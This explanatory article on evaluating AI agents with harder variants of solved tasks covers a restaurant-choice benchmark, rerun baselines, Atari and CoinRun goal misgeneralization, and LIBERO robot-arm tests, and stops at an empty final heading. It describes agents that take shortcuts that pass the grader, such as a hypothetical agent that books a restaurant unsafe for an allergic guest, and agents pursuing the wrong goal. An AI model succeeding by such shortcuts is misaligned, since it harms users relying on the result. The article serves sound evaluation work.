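# How harder versions of solved tasks test whether an AI agent's success is brittle

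## What a harder variant can show about a successful run

An AI agent is a system that completes a task over several steps, such as reading files, running programs, moving a robot arm or playing a game, and uses the result of each action to decide what to do next. Evaluators usually score agents by the share of tasks they complete. A pass shows that the agent reached the required result once, but not how it did so or whether it would succeed again if the task changed a little. To test this, evaluators change tasks that an agent already passes and count how often it fails the new versions. Most of the work in this kind of evaluation is finding out why the agent failed. Its earlier success may have depended on some accident of the original task, but it is also possible that the new version is too hard for it, that its first success was lucky, or that the test has a fault.

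*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) sets AI assistants 100 everyday tasks, one of which is to pick a restaurant where a woman called Zainab and three friends can have dinner that evening. The agent has to write a short note that names one place, rules out the near-misses and lists the files it used to decide on budget and timing. It has 180 files to work from, including emails, receipts, calendar entries, saved web pages and a group chat. One friend cannot eat shellfish and another cannot eat sesame. The group wants to keep to its usual spending, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. A saved page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says a private party has taken it over. Baan Thai has a free table, but at the wrong branch. The right answer is Kesar Kitchen, which has confirmed a table for four at 7:15 and noted both allergies.

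An agent could pass this task in two ways. It could list the constraints, check every restaurant against them and find that only Kesar Kitchen meets them all. Or it could search the inbox for "booking confirmed", choose the restaurant in that email and then read the other files to find reasons for the choice. Zainab makes this shortcut more tempting by writing in the chat that they should use an existing booking if there is one. Both agents would submit the same note and get the same grade, because a language model judge checks the files the agent created or changed against nine criteria. An evaluator who sees only the grades cannot tell which agent considered the allergies before choosing.

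Suppose Kesar Kitchen had written again at five o'clock to say it could no longer keep sesame out of its dishes, and another restaurant on the list had met every constraint. The agent that checks would switch to the other restaurant. The agent that searches for a confirmation would send the friend with the sesame allergy to Kesar Kitchen. Both agents are hypothetical, since Koc and colleagues graded results and did not sort the runs by method, but the later cases depend on the same difference between agents.

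The *base task* is the original task, which the agent passes at least some of the time. A *variant* is any changed version of it, whether or not it is harder, and a base task and its variants form a *task family*. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run: the agent's observations, its reasoning where visible, its actions and the result. Anthropic also calls this a "transcript" or "trace". The *harness* is the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. A *narrow path* is a successful trajectory that depends on features of the base task that the goal does not require, such as an email with a convenient subject line. *Brittleness* means failure on a variant because the agent's successes relied on a narrow path, not because the variant exceeds its general abilities. Since this definition depends on the cause of failure, a failure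 rate alone cannot establish brittleness.

### Kinds of variant

A *solution-preserving variant* is one that can still be solved by the method that solves the base task. For example, an evaluator could rename the restaurants, shuffle the folders or write the dates in another format. Whether a variant is solution-preserving depends on the method. With the late email about sesame, the general method of checking each restaurant against each constraint still gives the right answer, but searching for a confirmation no longer does. An agent that passes the base task repeatedly and then fails this variant was therefore probably not using the general method.

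Failure on this kind of variant is the best evidence of brittleness. It can still mislead, because a change that leaves the method intact may make one of its steps harder. If the evaluator moves the allergy note from an email to a photograph of a handwritten card, the agent may fail because it reads handwriting badly. One way to guard against this error is to use a *control variant*, which changes the task about as much without changing the feature under test, as in the altered maths problems discussed later.

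A *scaled variant* needs the same procedure with more items or steps, for example twelve guests and thirty restaurants where the base task has four guests and five restaurants. An agent may fail it because it relied on a shortcut, or because it has a sound method but a small chance of a slip at every step, and those chances accumulate over a long task. A failure therefore shows how far the agent can carry a procedure, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent had the right one.

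A *solution-breaking variant* looks similar to the base task but needs a different method. Suppose none of the five restaurants meets every constraint. Checking them one by one no longer produces a recommendation, so the agent has to report that none qualifies or search beyond the pages Zainab saved. An agent that names one of the five anyway has applied a familiar routine where it does not fit. A less damning explanation is that the agent has no other method available. An evaluator can test for this with a separate task that explicitly calls for the other method. If the agent solves that task but still fails the variant, it was able to use the method but did not recognize that the variant required it.

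Evaluators can also arrange variants in *stages*, so that each builds on what the agent left behind at the previous one. For example, the next day Zainab moves the dinner to Thursday and adds a fifth guest, and the agent has to start from its own note. Staging suits software even better, since the agent can write a program and then have to extend it repeatedly. A late failure can expose a weakness that the first grade missed, because the first program met its specification but was hard to extend. Late failures are also the hardest to attribute, because a mistake at one stage spoils the stages after it, and the growing pile of material makes each stage a scaled variant as well. Agents that did different work at the start also face different tasks later.

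Many of these changes leave the task no harder for a person. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, from November 2026, gives an example using single questions, where the model has no environment to act in. It describes a test of 544 elementary prompts, one of which asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test is meant to measure whether models can answer such questions, and slight variations of them, every time.

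In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with changes that a human clerk would hardly notice. They changed the naming conventions of the agent's tools and the format of the data returned to it. In a separate test, they reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, as when "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan". An agent that fails when a database returns its columns in a different order shows what they call "practical brittleness".

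Most of the 15 models tested coped well with the altered formats, while the rewordings separated the models far more. Few people would have predicted that order of difficulty from their own experience of the tasks. How easy people find a variant is still useful evidence. When a variant needs no new knowledge and no extra steps, it is less plausible that an agent failed because the variant was too hard in general, though this is still possible because agents can struggle with things people find trivial.

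### The paired comparison

The basic measurement is a paired comparison. The evaluator runs the same agent on each base task and on its variant, sets aside the tasks whose base form the agent failed, and reports how often it failed the variant among the rest:

loss rate = (tasks passed in base form and failed as a variant) ÷ (tasks passed in base form)

Pairing each task with its variant matters because the question concerns particular successes. Rabanser and colleagues instead measure robustness as accuracy on the changed tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If an agent passes 60 of 100 base tasks and 60 of their 100 variants, its ratio is 1, even if it failed the variants of 15 tasks it had passed and passed the variants of 15 it had failed. The ratio is useful for judging how well an agent will do overall under changed conditions, but it doesn't show those 15 new failures,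 which are the evidence about what the original successes depended on.

Everything except the task has to stay the same. The harness alone can change a score by more than many variants do. In ShellBench, the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, on identical tasks. An evaluator who ran the base tasks in Pi and the variants in Claude Code would record a drop of about ten points even if the variants were no harder. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents work through a computer's command line, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources.

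Reading trajectories helps to catch such effects. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, who works on Anthropic's Applied AI team, found what looked like a substantial gain for a newer model on an evaluation that involved database queries. When he read the transcripts, he saw that the newer model tended to cap the number of rows its queries returned. This habit is defensible in ordinary use, and here it happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. The account comes from a software vendor's blog and concerns two models on one test, but scores on a base task and its variant could also differ for a reason nobody intended to measure.

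The grading needs the same scrutiny. Of 531 attempts at the dinner task, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the note did not name all the required files. Koc and colleagues count a task as passed only if the agent meets every criterion, so these attempts received the same grade as one that recommended a closed restaurant. The rate of this failure also varied by harness. With the model GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness failed on the file names alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. If a variant of the dinner task produced more failures, an evaluator would need to check which criteria the agents missed before concluding anything about how they choose restaurants.

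### What an identical rerun loses

Suppose an agent fails the harder variants of a quarter of the tasks it passed. Whether that is a sign of brittleness depends on what share of the passed tasks it would fail if it tried them again unchanged.

If an agent solves 50 tasks 90% of the time and another 50 only 30% of the time, one run passes an average of 45 of the easier tasks and 15 of the harder ones, 60 in all. If the same agent then reruns the same tasks and the two attempts are independent, its chance of passing both times is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for an easier task and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for a harder one. On average, it passes 40.5 easier tasks and 4.5 harder ones both times, 45 in all. The rerun therefore fails about a quarter of the 60 tasks the first run passed, even though the tasks haven't changed.

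The agent has not become worse, because on average the rerun also passes 15 of the 40 tasks that the first run failed, so its total is again 60. But the paired comparison includes only tasks that the agent passed the first time, so it can only show losses. The agent was also luckier than usual on this set of tasks. On the rerun, it fails an average of 10.5 of the 15 harder tasks it had passed and 4.5 of the 45 easier ones.

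In general, if the agent solves task *i* with probability p_i, an identical rerun loses this share of the passes:

rerun loss = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ÷ Σ p_i

An evaluator cannot determine this baseline from the average score. The table shows three agents that each pass 60 of 100 tasks in a typical run.

| How often the agent solves the tasks | Passes in one run | Passes in both runs | Share of passes lost |
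|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks always, 40 never | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 50 tasks 90% of the time, 50 tasks 30% of the time | 60 | 45 | 25% |
| All 100 tasks 60% of the time | 60 | 36 | 40% |

A loss of 30% on the variants would be striking for the agent in the top row but barely worth mentioning for the one in the middle row. For the agent in the bottom row, it would be lower than the loss from rerunning the unchanged tasks. So the evaluator has to rerun the base tasks in the same setup and compare the two losses on the same set of passed tasks. If the agent in the middle row fails 40% of the variants and 25% of the reruns, the change in the tasks accounts for about 15 percentage points, or 9 of the 60 tasks. Significance tests, covered later, help to decide whether chance could explain an excess of that size. Even an excess caused by the change in the tasks may come only partly from brittleness,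 because the variants may be harder for any method.

The ratio of overall accuracies avoids most of this problem because chance gains and losses cancel in the totals, but it doesn't show which tasks the agent solved in one version and failed in the other. An evaluator who reports the paired loss, the rerun loss and both overall scores lets readers check these figures against one another.

Setting a language model's temperature to zero, which minimizes the randomness in its choice of words, does not remove all chance variation from an agent's results. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever the model allowed and ran every task five times. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it consistently. The researchers attribute such leftover variation to technical causes, such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers. A rerun baseline is therefore necessary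 even for an agent that is supposed to be deterministic.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Two standard measures of repeated attempts are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and the agent solves a task with probability p, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Evaluators average each measure over the tasks. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k indicates which tasks the agent can solve at all, while pass^k indicates how reliably it solves them.

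ShellBench reports both for k = 3. In November 2026, Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at every task in each combination. One model did not run in one harness, which left 59 pairings of model and harness and 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, at least one of three attempts 75.1% of the time, and all three 48.8% of the time.

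If Astra had an equal and independent 62.5% chance on every task, it would pass all three attempts on 0.625³ = 24.4% of tasks, half the observed figure. It would pass at least one of three on 94.7% of tasks, far more than it did. Its successes cluster on the same tasks. It passed every attempt on about half of the tasks, passed none on about a quarter, and had mixed results on the remaining 26.3%. Astra therefore lies somewhere between the top two rows of the table.

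The three published rates imply that an identical rerun would lose about 14% of Astra's passes. From those rates, Astra passed exactly two of three attempts in about 14.8% of cases and exactly one in about 11.5%. Two attempts chosen at random from the three would both be passes in all of the 48.8% of cases with three successes and in a third of the 14.8% with two, for a total of 53.7%. Dividing that by the 62.5% chance that any one attempt passes gives 86%, the share of passes that a rerun would repeat. The same calculation on the averages over all 59 pairings (44.4%, 61.2% and 28.2%) gives a loss of about 25%. An evaluator who applied the strongest model's 14% to a typical model would therefore mistake a good deal of ordinary variation for an effect of the variants.

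Some of this variation comes from the grader. When Koc and colleagues had the automated judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. This is a reason for caution in using the variation to measure how consistent the agents are. It is less of a problem when the reruns serve as a baseline for the variants, because the judge's inconsistency will affect both, as long as the variants are no harder to grade.

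Repeated attempts also offer a better starting point for the paired comparison. In the worked example, the agent fails 25% of the tasks it passed once when it reruns them, but only about 12% of the tasks it passed three times in a row when it tries them a fourth time, because that set includes fewer lucky passes. The drawback is that the set shrinks from 60 tasks to about 38, almost all from the easier half.

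An agent with a high pass^k can still be brittle. One that always searches the inbox for a confirmed booking could pass the dinner task on every attempt, because the email is always there. Its rerun loss would be zero, but it would fail if the restaurant wrote again about the sesame.

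## Game-playing agents on changed levels and rules

Much of this method comes from late-2010s research on video games. Its agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. At each step, a neural network receives the screen image and chooses an action, and the game returns any points earned. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to more points more likely. After millions of frames, the network may play better than a person.

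Researchers usually reported the agent's score on the same game it had trained on. The standard collection was the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari 2600 games whose layouts and enemies follow the same rules in testing as in training. In a road-crossing game, an agent that has learned when to step out between particular cars can score as well as one that watches the traffic. Evaluators add some randomness, typically by making the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. This stops a fixed list of button presses from working, but an agent can still succeed by relying on a regularity in the game itself.

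### Altered Atari games

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, and then changed the layout but not the rules governing the ball. They raised the paddle by a few pixels in one variant and put a wall in the middle of the screen in another. They compared A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with their system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan. With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points from the picture alone and 11.1 when it also received the positions of objects. Their system averaged 41.4.

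A3C's score of 0.6 is weak evidence that it was brittle, because Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on standard Breakout. The drop would be large if A3C had scored 40 there, but small if it had scored 2. They trained A3C for only 200,000 frames, so it may never have played the original game well.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) reported the missing scores in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. Their variants were game modes that Atari's designers included decades earlier to entertain players, so nobody chose the changes to make an AI agent fail. The researchers trained DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future points each action will bring, for 50 million frames on the default mode and then tested it on the others. They also trained new agents on each changed mode for the same number of frames. The last column below gives the score from repeating the single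 best action throughout the changed game.

| Change | Score on the original | Same agent on the changed game | Fresh agent trained on the changed game | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars vary their speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Breakout: bricks hidden until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders: shields move sideways | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
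| Space Invaders: aliens hidden until hit | 698.8 | 179.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |
| Hero: play starts at level 5 | 9,034.4 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |

Agents trained from scratch on a changed game help show whether it is harder to learn than the original. In Space Invaders with moving shields, such an agent scored slightly more than DQN did on the original, so the mode was no harder for this algorithm to learn. The agent trained on the original game still lost 63% of its score. The result is less clear for Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, with heavier traffic, because even the agents trained from scratch scored only 4.8. But an agent that ignored the cars and just repeated one action scored 5.0, more than the trained agent.

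Farebrother and colleagues also tested copies of the agent saved every 500,000 frames. In two of the three changed Freeway modes, the score rose at first and then fell as training on the original game continued. Since an earlier copy had handled these modes better, difficulty alone cannot explain the later failure. Two standard remedies for overfitting, randomly switching off parts of the network during training and penalizing large weights, raised the score in heavier traffic from 0.2 to 5.8. But they lowered the score on the original game from 31.4 to 25.9 and worsened performance on Breakout with hidden bricks.

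The result for the maze game Hero is harder to interpret. The agent could reach level 3 or 4 when it started from the beginning but scored almost nothing when it started at level 5. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorized routes, since level 5 adds few new rules. But level 5 is also a harder maze that the agent had never seen, so the low score could be due to either memorization or the added difficulty.

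### Generated levels and the moved coin

An Atari game has fewer than ten modes on average, which limits how many variants an evaluator can try. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, got around this with CoinRun, a game whose levels come from a program. A character starts at the far left, has to get past fixed and moving obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. Each level follows from a number called a seed, so an evaluator can train an agent on exactly *n* levels and test it on levels it has never seen:

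generalization gap(n) = average score on the n training levels − average score on unseen levels

An agent trained on few levels can score well by memorizing each one, so the gap between its scores on training levels and unseen levels can be large. The gap should shrink as the number of training levels grows, because memorizing becomes harder and general skill at running and jumping helps more. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun so that existing algorithms can learn to play every level almost perfectly, given enough levels and training time. So if an agent trained on a few levels fails on unseen ones, the reason is not that those levels are too hard for the algorithm to learn.

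A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 such games. Its programs vary the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. Researchers commonly train agents on the first 200 levels of each game and test them on the full range, as *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did. For CoinRun, *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared agents trained on 500 levels with an agent trained on unlimited levels. The comparison indicates how much of the shortfall on new levels more varied training could remove.

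Unseen levels come from the same program as the training levels, so they share any pattern the program puts into every level. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved it to random reachable places. Agents trained on the usual levels still avoided enemies and obstacles well, but they often missed the coin and continued to the end of the level. During training, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end had earned the same reward, so a perfect score could not show which one an agent had learned.

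The trajectories are also evidence against difficulty as the explanation. An agent that reaches the far end can cross the level, so it probably had the skill to collect a coin in the middle. Its success is narrow because, although it moves well, its target depends on where the coin happened to be.

An agent that runs to the right will collect some coins by accident, so the failure is easy to underestimate. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it did run straight past coins. Langosco and colleagues similarly counted how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin. The agents missed real coins less often than invisible ones, so the real coins had some effect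 on what they did.

The standard agent in the 2023 experiment had trained on 100,000 different levels, but it did not learn to seek the coin because the coin was in the same place in every one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the trained agent to collect coins anywhere in a level.

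### Failure on an easier game

When a variant is easier than the original, difficulty is a much less plausible explanation for failure, because a method that solves the original should also solve a less demanding version. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a brittle agent would fail either a hard or an easy variant 90% of the time, while an agent with a sound method would fail the hard one 60% of the time and the easy one 5% of the time. The brittle agent is then 1.5 times as likely as the sound one to fail the hard variant, and 18 times as likely to fail the easy one. An evaluator who initially considered brittleness and soundness equally likely should be 60% confident of brittleness after a failure on the hard variant and about 95% confident after a failure on the easy one. The argument holds whenever the easier variant lowers the sound agent's failure rate more than the brittle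 agent's.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built a set of Atari variants based on this argument. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variants of over 33 games, most of them meant to be as easy as the original or easier. It changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory during play, because the games' source code is not public. The researchers tested six standard kinds of agent on 32 variants of 17 games, with 30 rounds per version and no further training. They left out a few games for one of the six.

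In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from that paddle. Diagrams of which parts of the screen influence the agent would not reveal whether it does, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues removed this clue by freezing the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, while leaving the ball in full view. DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

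The table gives typical scores before and after six of the changes. PPO and IMPALA are other reinforcement learning algorithms, and the people were volunteers recruited online.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
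| Boxing: player's colour becomes red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Space Invaders: shields shifted 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The Freeway result is the most striking, since crossing a road of parked cars should be trivial. The agents' performance depended on where the cars were parked. In a second variant, "stop all cars edge", the cars stand elsewhere, and PPO scored 39, more than on the original game. MDQN, a modified DQN, scored 34 on the original, 40 on this variant and 0.4 on the first. The agents may have learned to wait for cars in certain positions to pass, which the parked cars never did, though the scores alone cannot confirm this.

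In Kangaroo, the player is a mother trying to reach her joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritize fighting over the rescue. Removing the monkeys made the route safe but also took away the agents' preferred source of points, so the fall to zero resembles the moved-coin case. The result shows that the agents did not climb to the joey, but not that they had become unable to.

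Not every simplification caused a failure. In the shooting game StarGunner, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when one type of enemy stopped moving. On average, IMPALA held up better than the other standard agents, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variants that people also played. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen or a picture reduced to those objects, but most changes to the rules still affected them. The best of these agents, which chooses actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 variants.

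### The comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues used human players to test whether each variant was easier than the original game. Each volunteer practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played a single variant for 15 minutes. The analysis covers 128 people. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants, which supports calling those 13 simplifications. They fell clearly on the Ms. Pac-Man variant and slightly on the Bank Heist variant, which adds police cars that chase the player. Every standard agent tested on the Bank Heist variant scored zero, but because of the added police cars, this is not a failure on an easier task.

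The researchers measured the change in each score relative to random play:

performance change = [(variant score − random score on variant) − (original score − random score on original)] ÷ |original score − random score on original|

By this measure, people improved by about 55% in Pong and DQN lost about 86%. But people still lost by 12 points on average, only slightly better than DQN's 15, while IMPALA won by 6. The volunteers were beginners with plenty of room to improve, whereas the agents had trained on 200 million frames, or roughly 900 hours of play. In Boxing, the colour change reduced the agents' performance to about the level people had played at throughout. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how well people and agents keep the skill they have than about which of them plays the variants better.

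Practice may also explain part of the human improvement. Everyone played the variant last, and no comparison group replayed the original, which would have been the human equivalent of the rerun baseline. The sample instructions for Freeway also state the change ("All cars are stopped"), a hint the agents did not receive. Only eight or nine people played each game, so some averages are very uncertain. In Frostbite, the average score rose from about 1,400 to 7,500, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. These weaknesses matter less for Freeway, where stopped cars are obviously easier to avoid, than for the more ambiguous variants.

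People may be brittle in the same way. Blüml and colleagues suggest that human Ms. Pac-Man players may have been tired by the time they reached the new maze or settled on a safe route that no longer existed.

The researchers conclude that the agents consistently choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The Pong result supports this well because the variant removes a specific clue that the agents could have been using. The Boxing result is less specific. An agent that no longer recognizes its own boxer in red has brittle perception, since the goal does not depend on colour, but its tactics may have been sound. To tell whether perception or tactics failed, an evaluator would need a control variant that changes the picture about as much but keeps the boxer's colour. Each agent also learned a single game from scratch, so the results do not apply directly to language-model agents, which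 can be given an unfamiliar game without any training on it.

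## Robot arms when objects move or the instruction changes

The game-playing agents took no instructions, so evaluators could change only the game. Many robot arms now run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that receives camera images, the arm's current position and an instruction in words, and produces the next few movements. Each movement commonly specifies how far the gripper shifts, how it turns and whether it opens or closes (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*). Because the model takes instructions, an evaluator can leave the scene unchanged and ask the arm to do something else in it.

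These models usually learn by imitation. Someone records demonstrations of each task, and training adjusts the network until it predicts the recorded movement from the picture and the instruction. Suppose the ketchup starts in the same place in every demonstration of putting it in a basket. The network could then predict the movement equally well by finding the ketchup or by memorizing where the arm goes in that scene, so training doesn't favor either method. Game agents that memorized their training levels could likewise do well in training without learning to handle new levels.

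LIBERO, the most widely used test for these models, does little to distinguish the two networks. It has a simulated arm and 40 household tasks in four suites of ten. In the Object suite, the arm puts one of ten groceries in a basket. In the Spatial suite, it picks up a black bowl from one of ten places and puts it on a plate. The Goal suite keeps the scene the same and varies what the arm should do. Most tasks in the Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, combine two steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it.

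Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write a task as τ = (ℓ, O, E, p₀, G), where ℓ is the instruction, O the objects, E the surroundings, p₀ the probability distribution of starting arrangements and G the check for success. LIBERO's test tasks keep ℓ, O, E and G from training. Only the starting distribution changes, from p₀ to a p₀′ that satisfies

d_TV(p₀, p₀′) ≤ ε

Here ε is small, and d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. In practice, the objects start so close to their training positions that the difference is almost invisible. An arm that repeats the demonstrated movement with a little tolerance can pass nearly every test.

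### Five kinds of change

In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues published variants of LIBERO tasks that change one aspect of a task at a time. Some variants change the colour, texture or size of objects. Others reword the instruction but keep its meaning, such as changing "pick up the bottle" to "grab the bottle". Others replace the workspace or start the objects in different places. The last kind gives the arm a new task, such as picking up the bowl instead of the bottle, using only objects and actions from the training data.

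The researchers tested OpenVLA, which is an open-source model, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, pi0 and pi0.5. They ran 50 episodes per task, as in standard LIBERO. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the 40 tasks.

| Change | OpenVLA | pi0 | pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Objects restyled | 96 | 90 | 96 |
| Instruction reworded | 98 | 92 | 96 |
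| Workspace replaced | 68 | 41 | 52 |
| Objects moved | 0 | 0.5 | 21 |
| New task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues summarize their results as a collapse from over 90% to 0.0%, but only the last two rows show that drop, and even there pi0.5 does not quite fit. Chance does not plausibly explain the zeros. An arm with a true success rate of 6% would fail 50 times in a row less than 5% of the time, and most of these tasks had success rates above 90% before they were changed. However, if the 50 episodes of a changed task differ as little as they do in standard LIBERO, they give a precise success rate for one new layout rather than a test across 50.

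When objects were moved, pi0.5 had an average success rate of 21%, but its results varied widely between tasks. It failed every episode on 25 of the 40 tasks and succeeded at least 88% of the time on seven. It put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet in 98% of episodes but never put the bowl there. Some of the moves may have left the relevant objects close enough to their old places for a familiar movement to work, or the model may be able to locate some objects but not others.

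The high scores for restyled objects and reworded instructions are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The bottle is still in the same place and still has to go to the same destination, so an arm that had only memorized the demonstrated movement would also pass. Moving the objects or assigning a new task can distinguish that arm from one that understands the task, because success then requires reading the instruction and finding the object.

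Zhou and colleagues may have tested OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, rather than the original. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the original at 76.5% on unchanged LIBERO and OpenVLA-OFT at 97.1%, which is much closer to the 97% in the table. The uncertainty does not affect the size of the drop, because Zhou and colleagues themselves measured the scores before and after the changes.

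### Signs of a replayed movement

Zhou and colleagues shifted objects by increasing distances to find out how far an object has to move before the arm fails. Success rates for OpenVLA and pi0 fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units, while pi0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units before its rate also fell to zero. The researchers do not convert these units to centimetres. An arm that locates the object should keep succeeding while the object is within reach. The drop to zero is consistent with an arm that repeats a memorized movement and tolerates small shifts, but also with one that can locate objects only near their training positions.

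The researchers also tested the arm when its usual movement no longer made sense. They removed the target object, replaced it with an unrelated one or turned the instruction into nonsense. The arm made nearly the same movement each time. In one task, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm reached for the soup. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", it still put the salad dressing in the basket.

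The test with the removed object is the best evidence of replay, since an arm that depended on seeing its target would have no reason to reach for the empty spot in the same way. The nonsense instruction is weaker evidence, because these models always produce some movement and "xxx" has no correct response. If a scene appeared with only one instruction in training, carrying out that instruction is a reasonable default. This does not explain the failures on the new tasks, where the instruction made sense and the arm still almost always failed. For these probes, Zhou and colleagues show pictures of individual runs and do not measure how similar the movements were, so it is unclear how often the arm behaves this way.

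When the workspace was replaced, the copy of OpenVLA trained on the Object suite fell from 99% to 0%, while the copy trained on the Goal suite still scored 97%. A fixed sequence of movements would work equally well on any table, so the arm is not simply playing back a recording. More likely, the models recognize a familiar scene and produce the movement that went with it in training. The instruction must also have some influence, because the ten Goal tasks share a scene and a model that ignored the words could not pass nearly all of them. The models seem to use the instruction to select a learned movement, but it does not reliably guide the arm to a new one.

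Combining two familiar instructions also caused failure. A model could put a bowl on the stove or turn on the stove when told to do only one, but when asked to do one and then the other, it consistently failed and instead made movements that resembled those from training.

When given the two tasks separately, all three models put the bowl on the stove at least 94% of the time and turned the stove on every time. If failures at each step were independent, the models would succeed at the combined task at least 94% of the time, so having more chances to fail does not explain this result. The cause may be that the arm had never had to turn on the stove with the bowl already on it. An evaluator could test this by starting with the bowl on the stove and giving the arm only the second instruction. If it succeeded, the problem would be in moving from one step to the next.

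### Degrees of change in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark based on LIBERO, has 10,030 changed tasks that vary the camera, lighting, background, image noise, instruction wording, layout and starting pose of the arm. Yin and colleagues tested a model that receives recent video as well as the current images. They trained it only on standard LIBERO, where it scored 97.5%. It succeeded on 78.4% of the changed tasks, with one attempt at each.

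The benchmark sorts nearly all its tasks into five difficulty levels. The model's success rate fell from 90.5% at level 1 to 88.1%, 83.4%, 74.3% and 56.3% at levels 2 through 5. This decline is much more gradual than the sudden drops in LIBERO-PRO, but the levels are based on how accurately four reference models performed each task, not on the size of the change. A small change that confused those models could therefore be at level 5, so the decline partly shows that this model has trouble with the same tasks as other models.

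The image-noise tests vary in severity. Success fell from 93% to 80% and then 39% as fog increased from low to high, and from 100% to 95% and then 76% as motion blur increased. Yin and colleagues found that the model did better under noise that left the shapes and positions of objects visible. A failure in heavy fog is weak evidence of brittleness, because even an arm with a sound method needs to see where the objects are.

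For every kind of change except rewording, LIBERO-Plus's official instructions include a label for the change, such as "table 1". Changing the background therefore also changes the instruction slightly, so these scores may partly reflect the added words. A control that adds the label without changing the scene would show whether they matter.

### A reasoning model trained without demonstrations

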